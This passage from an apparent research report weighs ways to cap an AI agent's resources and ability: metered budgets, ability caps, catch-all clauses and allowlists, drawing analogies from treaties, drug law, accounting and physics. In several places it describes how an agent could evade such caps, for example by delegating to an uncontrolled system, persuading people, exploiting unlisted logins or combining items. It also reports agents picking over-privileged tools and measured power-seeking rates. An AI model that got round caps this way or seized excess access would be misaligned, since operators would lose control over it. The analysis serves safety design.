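A cap requires knowing an agent's level of ability, which METR's results measure less reliably than the rate at which ability grows. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

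METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting an error in METR's own curve-fitting lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. It explains that the results become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solve more of the tasks.

Time horizon is also an uneven measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule that an agent's horizon may at most double would be strict for some agents and lax for others.

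The level also depends on the goals. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A different selection of tasks could easily have moved the horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report for their internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the projections, but a regulator would still have to decide which kind of work counts.

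### What a meter costs

Counting tokens or dollars is far simpler. The table compares a metered budget, such as one of Ye and Tan's, with two of the attempts to measure ability.

| Quantity | Work required | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | Add up the count after each model call | In one trial, use reached 140% of the budget before the monitor stopped the agent |
| Effective empowerment | Record hundreds of runs and train an estimator | Invalid commands can count as influence, and unused abilities don't count |
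| Time horizon | About 1,000 runs and one to two weeks, with people checking for cheating | The 95% interval for one model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours |

Once the runs exist, estimating empowerment isn't especially expensive. For the simulated websites, training the estimator added about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs. But new runs are needed whenever the agent or its environment changes enough to matter, whereas a token counter works the same way for every model.

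METR measures and limits the tokens and time used in each run of its own tests. Staff can set these limits directly, and afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens. If the limit was too low, the test understates what the model can do.

A meter also provides an upper bound, which trials can't. If an agent's only means of payment is a prepaid account with five dollars in it, and the provider refuses any payment that exceeds the balance, the agent can't spend six dollars from that account under any policy. The engineer doesn't need to try every policy or know what the agent wants, because the provider enforces the limit. But the limit applies only to the money in that account, and what five dollars can achieve depends on what the agent knows how to buy.

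## What have law, accounting and physics found when they define things by function?

Several fields have had to work with functional definitions, even though no instrument measures usefulness. One treaty defines weapons by purpose, a British law defines drugs by effect, and accountants define an economic resource by the benefits it could produce. Quantum physicists use a more abstract method that starts by listing what is freely available.

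### Weapons defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons without naming them all. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. It counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine that a waterworks keeps to disinfect water is therefore not a chemical weapon, but it becomes one if somebody plans to gas people with it. This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, applies the rule to other items with peaceful uses.

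The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that name chemicals or families of chemicals for declaration and inspection. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic known warfare agents and the key ingredients for making them. The schedules stayed the same from April 1997 until June 2020 (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

The general definition mattered in March 2018, when somebody in Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly investigated. The OPCW's scientific advisers had considered these agents in 2011 but couldn't verify the published accounts. Nine days after the attack, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated in the use of chemical weapons, which Russia denied. The treaty covered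 the poison, even though it was not on any schedule, because attacking people is not a permitted purpose.

Putting novichoks on the list took much longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018, and Russia made a rival proposal the next month. On 27 November 2019 the member states adopted the first proposal in the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and a revised version of the second in the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The new entries took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack in Salisbury.

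Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* explains that adding novichoks to Schedule 1 made them subject to declaration and verification under that schedule's particularly strict rules. The addition didn't change whether they were legal as weapons. Companies need to know which chemicals to declare, and inspectors can't tell what a chemical is for by looking at a tank. Kelle points out that even checking whether a molecule belongs to a scheduled family is difficult for officials who aren't chemists.

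The joint proposal described families of compounds instead of single compounds to try to anticipate variants. By one estimate, the description covered about 300 billion possible molecules, not counting those that contain certain rings. In August 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but fell under neither. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated.

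The general definition also covered the Navalny poison, but that didn't establish who was responsible. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia to clarify four points. Russia sent a lengthy set of documents that, according to Kelle, did not address those points.

A weapons programme that develops unlisted poisons is a lot like an agent that searches for gaps in a resource list, although it isn't clear that the poisoners chose their poison because it was unlisted. The treaty's definition of a weapon is a poor model for a cap because it depends on intentions, and a cap is supposed to work without anyone knowing the agent's intentions. The treaty's definition of a toxic chemical is closer to a functional definition of a resource, since it depends only on what the chemical can do. But it covers far too much to ban outright, so the treaty also lists permitted purposes,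 including industry, farming, medicine, research and law enforcement.

### Drugs defined by effect

British drug makers openly looked for gaps in the law. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls the drugs in its schedules, so each time the government added one, sellers could switch to a slightly different molecule. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) lists ending this game of "cat and mouse" among the aims of the 2016 Act.

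The 2016 Act bans producing, supplying or importing any substance for human consumption if it is "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance has that effect if it stimulates or depresses the central nervous system and so affects the person's mental functioning or emotional state. That definition would cover coffee and beer, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food, medicines and the drugs that the 1971 Act already controls.

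To prove a drug's effect in court, a prosecutor needs a forensic laboratory to match the seized sample to a reference sample of a particular substance. If scientists have already tested that substance in vitro (in laboratory glassware, not in people), the government supplies the results and a statement from an expert witness. If the substance is new, the police have to wait for tests before deciding whether to prosecute. So the Act covers a new molecule from the day somebody makes it, but enforcement still relies on a kind of list of substances that laboratories have already identified and tested.

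Some defendants argued that nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, was an exempt medicine, and others that it wasn't psychoactive within the meaning of the Act. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. Other defendants argued that laboratory tests couldn't show that synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis, were psychoactive. Crown Courts ruled that the substances in those cases fell under the Act.

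The Home Office counted 272 prosecutions and 183 convictions under the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 in England, Wales and Scotland, but found too little evidence to say whether convictions were hard to get. In 2017 there were 215 prosecutions under the Act in England and Wales, compared with about 42,000 under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. This gap is weak evidence that offences under the 2016 Act are hard to prove, because the 1971 Act covers drugs that are far more popular and also makes it a crime to possess them. The 2016 Act bans possession alone only in prisons and other places of custody.

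The definition worked well against open sales. Within six months, police had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold the new drugs, and 31 other shops had closed. Among people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales, the share who had used such drugs in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. The Home Office thought the Act had probably caused much of this fall, though it had no comparison group because the ban was nationwide.

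New substances kept appearing. The Home Office's testing programme found eight in 2016/17, the same as the year before, although its samples were small and varied from year to year. Drug makers may still have wanted to avoid the heavier penalties of the 1971 Act, or the laws of other countries. Many sales also moved from shops to street dealers.

Meanwhile, the government went on adding drugs to the 1971 list, including 29 in June 2017 alone. The two laws sometimes conflicted. In December 2016 the government's advisers recommended temporary listing for several drugs, including etizolam, a sedative. The minister refused, because temporary listing would have taken the drugs out of the 2016 Act, and possessing them in prison would no longer have been an offence.

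Nitrous oxide joined the permanent list in 2023. The minister for crime, Chris Philp, cited its wide availability and a rise in reports of harm, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government plans to make nitrous oxide a controlled substance*. *The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) Order 2023* adds two words, "Nitrous oxide", to the list of Class C drugs. The government's *Nitrous oxide ban guidance* explains that supplying the gas for its psychoactive effects was already illegal. Possessing it to get high became illegal on 8 November 2023.

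The functional definition already covered the gas, but Parliament had attached milder rules to the definition than to the list. The gas returned to a list because the government wanted the stricter rules to apply. It is understandable that lawmakers would hesitate to punish people merely for having something that fits a very broad description.

Of the four cases, this one most resembles an agent that searches for gaps. The sellers were inventive, had a strong incentive and changed their products in response to each new rule. When the definition no longer had an obvious gap, some found ways to avoid detection instead. Many shopkeepers stopped selling before the Act took effect, but they had premises, names and a fear of prosecution, and it would be unwise to expect an AI agent to respond the same way.

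### Resources that accountants leave out

Accountants define a resource much as this report's title does. The International Accounting Standards Board, which sets standards for company accounts, defines an economic resource in its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018) as "a right that has the potential to produce economic benefits". The benefits needn't be likely, as long as the right would, in at least one circumstance, give the company benefits that aren't available to everyone else.

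An earlier accounting definition of an asset required "expected" benefits. In *Asset definition and supporting concepts*, a 2016 IFRS Foundation paper, the board's staff recommended replacing that word with "potential to produce". Under that wording, a right that will probably prove worthless can still be a resource. Something a company got for nothing can also be a resource, so the definition avoids the mistake of treating a login an agent found as worthless because the agent paid nothing for it.

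To be an asset, an economic resource must also be under the company's control. A company *recognises* an asset when it includes it in the accounts with a figure in money, but not every asset is recognised. Under the Framework, recognition must give readers relevant information and a faithful picture, and the benefits must justify the cost. If every available estimate is too uncertain to be useful, the company doesn't recognise the asset, though it may need to describe it in the notes.

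Accounting's conditions for recording an asset can exclude valuable brands. Suppose one company buys a brand for £10 million, while another spends £10 million on advertising and builds an equally valuable brand. The first records an asset, but the second records an expense, and its brand usually never appears on its balance sheet. IAS 38, the IFRS Foundation's standard on intangible assets, requires a probable benefit and a cost that the company can measure reliably. A purchase normally meets both conditions, because the buyer wouldn't have paid without expecting a benefit and the price is known. Spending on a company's existing brand always counts as an expense, because nobody can separate it from spending on the business as a whole.

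The difference between the two companies comes from the evidence a purchase leaves behind, not from how useful their brands are. Priced items are easier to count, so in practice a definition based on potential benefits favours the kind of thing a resource list would have included anyway.

The requirement that a company control its assets excludes other useful things. A company can't usually stop skilled employees from leaving or loyal customers from going elsewhere, so under IAS 38 neither group normally counts as an asset. If one party holds a resource on behalf of another that controls it, the resource counts under the Framework as an asset only of the party in control. By that test, an AI agent that finds its employer's cloud login has gained nothing, since the employer still controls the account. A cap on what the agent can do would therefore have to count what it can access as well as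 what it owns.

The Framework is more helpful about combinations, because it lets accountants treat several rights as a single unit if a business uses them together and estimates their benefits together. This suits the earlier example of a key and an address that are worthless apart, although someone has to notice that they belong together. The Framework also warns that dividing things into smaller units generally raises the cost of accounting for them.

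Investors have an interest in what the accounts leave out. Slides from the IFRS Foundation show that the IASB wants to make IAS 38 more suitable for newer kinds of intangible items. The IFRS Foundation's *Intangible Assets* reports that the board decided on 19 November 2026 to begin a targeted review of the standard's recognition requirements. The board is still working out which intangible resources should be recorded at a value in the accounts, more than eight years after it issued its broad definition.

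This case only partly resembles an agent under a cap. Companies know the rules and have reasons to arrange their affairs so that their accounts look good, but an omission has different consequences. A company that leaves out its own brand looks poorer than it is, which many accountants would regard as the safer mistake. If an agent's most useful possessions don't count, it looks weaker than it is, and a cap would let it acquire more.

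### Listing what is free

In a *resource theory*, physicists first specify which operations are free, meaning that anyone can perform them as often as they like. Anything these operations can produce from nothing is also free, and everything else is a resource. *A Mathematical Theory of Resources* (2014), by Bob Coecke, Tobias Fritz and Robert Spekkens, sets out the general mathematics.

For example, suppose anyone in a room at 20°C can have unlimited material at that temperature. A cup of boiling water is then a resource, because it could power a small engine as it cools. A block of ice is also a resource, because an engine can run on heat flowing from the room into the ice. Someone listing hot things as resources might easily forget the ice, but a definition by function includes it without anyone having to think of it in advance.

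This definition doesn't mention usefulness, so it also avoids the circularity that troubled management scholars, but it doesn't guarantee that every resource is useful for something. Ryuji Takagi and Bartosz Regula proved in *General Resource Theories in Quantum Mechanics and Beyond* (2019) that every resource is useful under certain conditions. The free states must form a *convex* set, meaning that any random mixture of free states is also free. The set must also be *closed*, meaning that any state that free states can approximate arbitrarily closely is also free. The basic theorem applies to systems of finite dimension, such as a fixed number of quantum bits.

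The tasks in the theorem are guessing games. A player puts a state into a box that performs one of several known operations on it, then measures the result to guess which operation it was. For every resource, there is a game in which the player guesses correctly more often with the resource than with any free state. The proof uses the same geometry as the earlier argument that an item that adds a new lottery must help with some goal. A flat surface can separate a closed convex set from any point outside it, and here the surface that separates the resource from the free states defines the game.

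The theorem also says how large the advantage can be. Let *s* be the smallest amount of some other state that must be mixed with one unit of the resource to make the mixture free. Physicists call *s* the *robustness* of the resource, and

largest possible value of (chance of success with the resource) / (best chance with a free state) = 1 + *s*.

For example, suppose a quantum bit is free if it is 0, 1 or a random choice between them, and a resource if it is a superposition of both. Half the time the box does nothing, and otherwise it reverses the sign of one part of the superposition. A free bit comes out the same in either case, so the player can only guess which happened, and is right half the time. An equal superposition comes out in one of two states that a measurement can tell apart perfectly, so the player is always right and the ratio is 2. Mixing the superposition with an equal amount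 of its sign-reversed version gives a random bit, which is free, so *s* = 1 and the formula also gives 2.

The result guarantees only that each resource is useful for at least one task, and the proof constructs that task to suit the resource. The useless lamp from earlier would also be a resource here if no free operation could produce it, because some game would reward the player for having it.

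One number is also not enough to determine which resources can be turned into which others. Two physicists in separate laboratories who can only act on their own particles and talk by telephone can't create *entanglement*, a quantum link between the particles. If they already share a pure entangled state, a set of probabilities describes its entanglement. In 1999 Michael Nielsen proved that they can convert one such state into another with certainty if and only if, for every *k*, the sum of the *k* largest probabilities in the starting state is no greater than the same sum in the target state.

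Take state *A*, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and state *B*, with 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.

| State | Largest | Two largest | Three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| *B* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

*A* can't become *B*, because 0.80 is greater than 0.75. *B* can't become *A*, because 0.50 is greater than 0.40. No single number can determine which state converts into which, because then the state with the higher number could always be turned into the other. Physicists have to compare all three sums. Some pairs therefore can't be ranked, as with the choice between a veto and extra tickets, but here there is no uncertainty about goals.

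Also in 1999, Daniel Jonathan and Martin Plenio showed that the first conversion becomes possible if the two physicists share another entangled state with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. This extra state is unchanged at the end, like a catalyst in chemistry. A login is similar, because an agent can use it without using it up.

A physicist decides which operations are free, and physical systems don't search for gaps in that definition. Calling web browsing free for an AI agent would be much riskier, because everything the agent could obtain by browsing would also be free. Defining resources by free operations still has one advantage over listing the resources. If someone forgets to list a free operation, anything that only that operation can produce counts as a resource, so the mistake makes the theory stricter, whereas forgetting an item on a resource list makes a cap looser.

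### The lists that remain

All of these fields kept lists. In the three practical cases, people use the functional definition to decide what belongs to a category, and a list or a narrower test for duties that depend on knowing exactly what to look for.

| Field | What the functional definition decides | What needs a list or a further test |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | whether using a poison breaks the treaty | which chemicals companies declare and inspectors check |
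| Psychoactive drugs | whether selling a substance is a crime | whether possessing it outside custody is a crime |
| Accounting | whether a right is an economic resource | whether it gets a figure in the accounts |

Quantum physics doesn't fit this pattern, because the only list it needs is of free operations. That list is enough because the physicist chooses the operations and can prove what follows from them. The ban on selling psychoactive drugs is also a partial exception. Police could act on it without waiting for anyone to name a substance, and most shops complied without a prosecution. A functional definition can evidently regulate behaviour by itself when the behaviour is visible and the people concerned can tell that the definition applies to them.

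Each practical definition also needs exceptions, such as those for farming chemicals, coffee or know-how that everyone has. These exceptions can create loopholes, and the defendants hoped to use one by calling nitrous oxide a medicine. The courts rejected that argument by looking at what the canisters were for, so they had to consider purpose even though the law defines drugs by effect.

The cases are least informative about speed. The member states of the OPCW could take 27 months to schedule the novichoks because the general ban already applied and new nerve agents rarely appear. A capable AI agent might find several new uses for its permissions in one afternoon. The functional definition would cover them all, but anyone working out what each was worth would have far less time than the chemists, judges and accountants did.

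## Can a definition by usefulness be turned into a cap?

The treaty and the drug laws used a functional definition alongside a list, and officials had months to move an item from the definition to the list. Someone capping an AI agent could use a functional definition in three ways. An *ability cap* limits the agent's measured ability directly. A *catch-all clause* keeps a resource list for metering but also counts anything else that is useful enough. An *allowlist* names what the agent may hold and bars everything else.

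### Limiting ability directly

An ability cap can be a penalty or a threshold. Under a penalty such as AUP's, an agent will still increase its ability if the gain outweighs the penalty. A threshold forbids any action that raises attainable utility by more than a set amount, however much the action would help with the task.

Enforcing a cap on usefulness requires estimating attainable utility before the agent acts, for every action it is considering and every goal in the set. Tests give only lower bounds on attainable utility, so an agent can be well over the threshold without any test showing it. If that happens, the agent keeps its new ability, and there is no list of resources to serve as a backup.

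A false alarm prevents the agent from taking a useful action. Naiff and Goel regard this as the better mistake, since overrating an action's impact only makes the agent less effective. They describe a cautious way to set a penalty: start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes its task. This works if some weights make the agent both useful and safe, and if people can tell when the weight is too low. Overman and Bayati adjust the weight after every action, but raise it only when somebody observes harm. A harmful action that nobody notices counts as harmless and lowers the weight.

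Delegation is a harder loophole to close. Naiff and Goel report the researcher Stuart Armstrong's argument about an agent that builds a second system and doesn't control it once it starts to act. A rule against losing ability still works, because building the system doesn't restore anything the agent has lost, but a rule against gaining ability, such as a cap, can fail because it measures only what the first agent can do. The agent could get around a cap in the same way by persuading a person to do the work.

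### Adding a catch-all clause to a list

A rule of this type might allow the agent 100,000 tokens and $5, and forbid it from keeping anything else that raises its average attainable utility by more than 0.1. A meter counts the tokens and dollars while the agent works. People test usefulness only for items that look new, and add any that exceed the limit to the list. This takes much less measurement than an ability cap.

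The clause has a lot to cover because meters are often designed to leave things out. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts the tokens agents write but not the environment's replies. *R³-Bench* (2026) counts an agent's tool actions only if they do problem-solving computation, so routine file operations don't count. These are sensible choices for studying how agents budget their effort. But if an agent opens a configuration file and finds a login, the first meter doesn't count the reply containing the login, and the second doesn't count opening the file.

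The *exposed interval* runs from when the agent discovers a use for an unlisted item until the item is on the list and the monitor can enforce the new limit. The clause covers the item throughout, but nothing stops the agent from using it until somebody recognises what it can do. The agent may have held the item for months before the interval begins, as with the archive of messages protected by old RSA keys.

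Suppose an agent discovers on a Monday that calendar bookings unlock doors. A reviewer reads the logs on Wednesday, tests take until Friday, and the new entry takes effect the following Monday. The exposed interval is seven days. If the agent discovers *r* uses a day and each takes *D* days to list, the average number of unlisted uses open to it at any time is

*r* × *D*.

An agent that makes one such discovery every two weeks has an average of 0.5 unlisted uses open to it at any time. If it makes three a day, the average rises to 21, and reviewers would have to work 42 times as fast to bring the average back to 0.5.

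The harm from a miss depends on whether the operator can undo it. Cancelling a login takes a minute, but the operator can't take back a file the agent has copied elsewhere or a method it has learned. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time and delays the agent.

The rule needn't forbid much useful work if the metered limits are generous, but tight limits can make an agent fail at more tasks. When Ye and Tan gave an agent 50 logic puzzles, it solved 70% with a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, and 86% with a 90-second limit and moderate reasoning.

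An operator could freeze every unfamiliar item an agent acquires until someone has tested it, so that the agent could not use the item before then. The rule would then work like an allowlist for those items.

### Listing what the agent may hold

Security engineers have long recommended *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent summarising the open issues in one code repository. It needs two tools, both limited to reading that repository. Whoever writes the allowlist has to know what is useful for this one task, which is much easier than knowing what is useful for many goals. If they forget something, the agent gets stuck and has to ask for it, so an omission makes the rule stricter, as it does with the physicists' free operations.

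Many agents work under the opposite of an allowlist. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), for example, gives an agent one graphics processor, eight processor cores, 64 GB of memory and budgets for time and model calls. It blocks some resources when the agent tries to reach them, but otherwise leaves the agent free to act. The agent can therefore use an item that nobody thought of, which an allowlist would bar.

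The disadvantage is friction, meaning wrongly refused requests, extra burden on users and delay. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging least-privilege systems by how much of this friction they cause, as well as by the attacks they prevent. It also recommends controlling the details of each action, such as the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment. With a calendar, for example, permission to book a room in the agent's own name is much narrower than permission to book one in anybody's name.

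People often avoid the friction by granting too much access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. Agents do use excess access when they have it. In a test of 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 language-model agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a more limited one would have been enough. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool the agent can see as authority it already has, and would reveal a high-risk tool only when the task needs it and the agent has authorisation.

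An allowlist can still allow unforeseen uses of something it permits. If the agent needs a web browser for its task, the list has to include the browser, which also allows everything the agent can work out how to do with it.

| | Ability cap | List with a catch-all clause | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures what | The agent or an overseer estimates ability for many goals | A meter counts listed items and reviewers test unfamiliar ones | The operator decides what one task needs |
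| When | Before each action | During the run for listed items, often after the agent has acquired the others | Before the run, and at each new request |
| Cost of a false alarm | A lost action | A review and a delay | A stalled task |
| Cost of a miss | A gain in ability that nobody notices | Free use of the item until somebody lists it | Free use of a permitted item for something unforeseen |
| Useful work forbidden | Potentially a lot, if the limit is cautious | Little, if the metered limits are generous | A lot, unless people answer requests quickly |

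### Why limits on single items don't limit ability

Under any of these rules, judging items one at a time can mislead, because an item's usefulness depends on what else the agent has. Suppose an agent can bring about 2 outcomes, and each of two permissions would open 2 more. If the outcomes' utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, either permission alone raises the agent's average attainable utility from 2/3 to 4/5, and both together raise it to 6/7. The table compares the permissions with the key and the address, which open 2 more outcomes only in combination.

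| Items | Gain from the first alone | Gain from the second alone | Sum of the two | Gain from both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.190 |
| Key and address | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.133 |

A limit on each item doesn't limit the total. A limit of 0.15 per item would allow both permissions, although together they add 0.190. Adding up the separate gains doesn't give the right total either. With ten such permissions the agent could bring about 22 outcomes, a gain of 0.290, but the ten separate gains add up to 1.33, which is impossible because the average started at 0.667 and can't exceed 1.

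For the permissions, the error is at least on the safe side. *Pandora's Box Problem With Time Constraints* (2024) and *Hitting the High Notes* (2020) both prove a general result about the expected value of the best option in a set. If *f*(*S*) is that value for the set *S*, then

*f*(*S*) + *f*(*T*) ≥ *f*(*S* ∪ *T*) + *f*(*S* ∩ *T*).

If each item only adds options of its own, the sum of the items' separate gains is at least as large as their joint gain. A cap on that sum may therefore be too strict, but it can't be too loose.

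Complementary items, such as the key and the address, break this guarantee. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, similarly proves that two agents who cannot reach a forbidden result alone may be able to reach it together, if it requires something from both. Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed more than one earlier result. Because these were ordinary tasks, this is evidence that complementary items are common, but not that dangerous combinations are.

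A separate cap on each agent therefore has the same weakness as a separate cap on each item. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) considers this problem in companies, where agents in different departments may hold permissions that combine. If one agent has the key and another has the address, an evaluator needs to test them together.

### Exchange rates and a single budget

A single budget would be simpler than a separate limit for each resource, but it requires exchange rates between resources. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) rates the privilege of tools out of 10. Some tools that can write data are rated 3 or 4, and some that can administer a system are rated 8 or 9. The ratings are meant to help an agent choose between tools. If an operator instead used them to cap an agent's total at 10, the agent could have up to three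 writing tools or one administrative tool. The operator would be assuming that an administrative tool is always worth two to three writing tools.

Usefulness has no such fixed rate. Suppose one permission opens 2 outcomes and another opens 8. The larger permission is worth 1.8 times as much as the smaller one to an agent that starts with 2 outcomes, and 3.2 times as much to an agent that starts with 20. A rate between the key and the address makes little sense, because each is worth nothing until the agent has the other.

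A logarithmic scale helps a little. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a measure of power, developed by Heitzig and Potham, that adds up across independent situations. Empowerment also adds up this way, so ten independent switches count as one bit each and ten bits in total. But the two permissions in the table add 1 bit each alone and only 1.58 bits together, because both add options to the same choice.

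Ye and Tan's separate budgets avoid exchange rates, and the monitor reports the largest fraction used. An agent that has used 90% of its tokens and 40% of its web searches is at 90%. Tokens are also easy to divide. An agent with 100,000 can give 60,000 to one helper and 40,000 to another without raising the total, and in 50 trials with three agents, delegated budgets never exceeded the overall limit. But with separate budgets, an agent can't exchange spare searches for more tokens. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) studies only limits on tool calls and leaves the more realistic case of several simultaneous limits to future work.

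A single budget for usefulness has to cover everything the agent holds, and usefulness has to be recalculated whenever the agent gets something new. A reviewer applying a catch-all clause should likewise test a new item together with the agent's existing ones. Spera's method makes part of this quick. If engineers have written down which capabilities combine to produce others, a computer can work out everything a given set makes possible in time proportional to the size of those rules, but it will miss any combination that nobody wrote down. Finding the smallest dangerous combinations is hard in general, though engineers can do it in advance.

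### The case for counting and the case for coverage

People who favour a plain list can point out that it already works. Ye and Tan compared eight widely used systems for building agents, and all eight limited time and the number of rounds. A monitor outside the agent can enforce such limits without the agent's cooperation, which matters because language models often exceed a tight token budget when they are only instructed to respect it. Two auditors who read the same meter get the same number, and they can tell whether an agent has gone over its token budget without discussing what goals it might have had. The operator can explain the rule to a customer in one sentence, and enforcing it takes almost no effort.

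Supporters of a functional cap would reply that the meter may be accurate but measure the wrong thing, for example if the agent found a cloud login. Song and colleagues see an advantage in their empowerment estimates because these could detect an agent taking administrative control even if nobody had listed that behaviour beforehand. Naiff and Goel think people may agree about the size of an effect even when they disagree about its value. For example, they say Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland impactful. Where people still disagree about the size, they suggest using the highest estimate.

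That answer works well for invasions but less well for logins, because two honest evaluators can easily disagree about whether a login adds 0.05 or 0.15. The case for a list is stronger for things an agent uses up, such as tokens and money, while coverage matters more for logins, permissions and knowledge.

### An alarm for very large gains

Measures of ability are unreliable for fine comparisons. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments, their three measures picked the same situation as best only about half the time. An alarm could be useful without making such comparisons. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power implies that a position from which an agent can bring about almost anything scores close to the maximum, whatever the goal distribution.

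The conference example shows what an alarm would have to distinguish. The table lists the veto, the two extra tickets and a new third item, the power to name the city. Each figure is the gain over the plain draw.

| Goal distribution | Veto | Two tickets | Power to name the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents easy to please | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| All agents hard to please | 0.167 | 0.267 | 0.667 |
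| Independent uniform utilities | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.250 |

Naming the city never scores below the veto or the tickets, even though the order of those two changes. But if all the goals are easy to satisfy, the veto scores as high as complete control, so no threshold can separate them. With goals that are hard to satisfy, an alarm set at 0.5 would go off only for complete control.

Another reason to use demanding goals is that POWER has a ceiling. Turner and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the reward of each goal's best state, averaged over goals. If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that can bring about 9 outcomes already averages 0.9, so even gaining the ability to bring about a million would raise its average by less than 0.1. An alarm set to respond to gains of 0.1 would go off when an agent went from 2 outcomes to 4, but not when it went from 9 to 900.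 If there are instead 1,000 possible outcomes and each goal requires a particular one, going from 9 to 900 raises the average from 0.009 to 0.9, a gain far above the alarm's threshold.

The alarm should respond to the agent's level of ability as well as to measured gains. Trials give lower bounds on ability, so a high score is good evidence of high ability, but a large measured gain may be an error.

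Song and colleagues' login experiment provides some evidence that such an alarm could work. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.112. The difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant, which makes sense because a correct username doesn't give access without the right password. But access to one shop's administration site is far less than near-absolute power. Song and colleagues also note that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, so an agent that gained power by persuading people might not set off the alarm.

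False alarms would be a problem because dangerous gains are rare. In *SysAdmin* (2026), language models worked as system administrators in a simulated environment, and each model's estimated rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%. When researchers explicitly prompted for the behaviour, the test detected it every time. Suppose an alarm also catches every real case but goes off in 5% of harmless runs. If 20 of 1,000 runs contain a dangerous gain, the operator gets 20 true alarms and 49 false ones. If only one run does, the operator gets one true alarm and about 50 false ones. An operator could reasonably pause the agent and have someone look at each case, but shutting it down automatically every time would waste a lot of work.

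A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but also make the alarm go off later. An agent that can bring about almost any outcome can probably prevent anyone from pausing it. The operator therefore has to set the threshold well below that level, where the choice of goals may again affect whether the alarm goes off.
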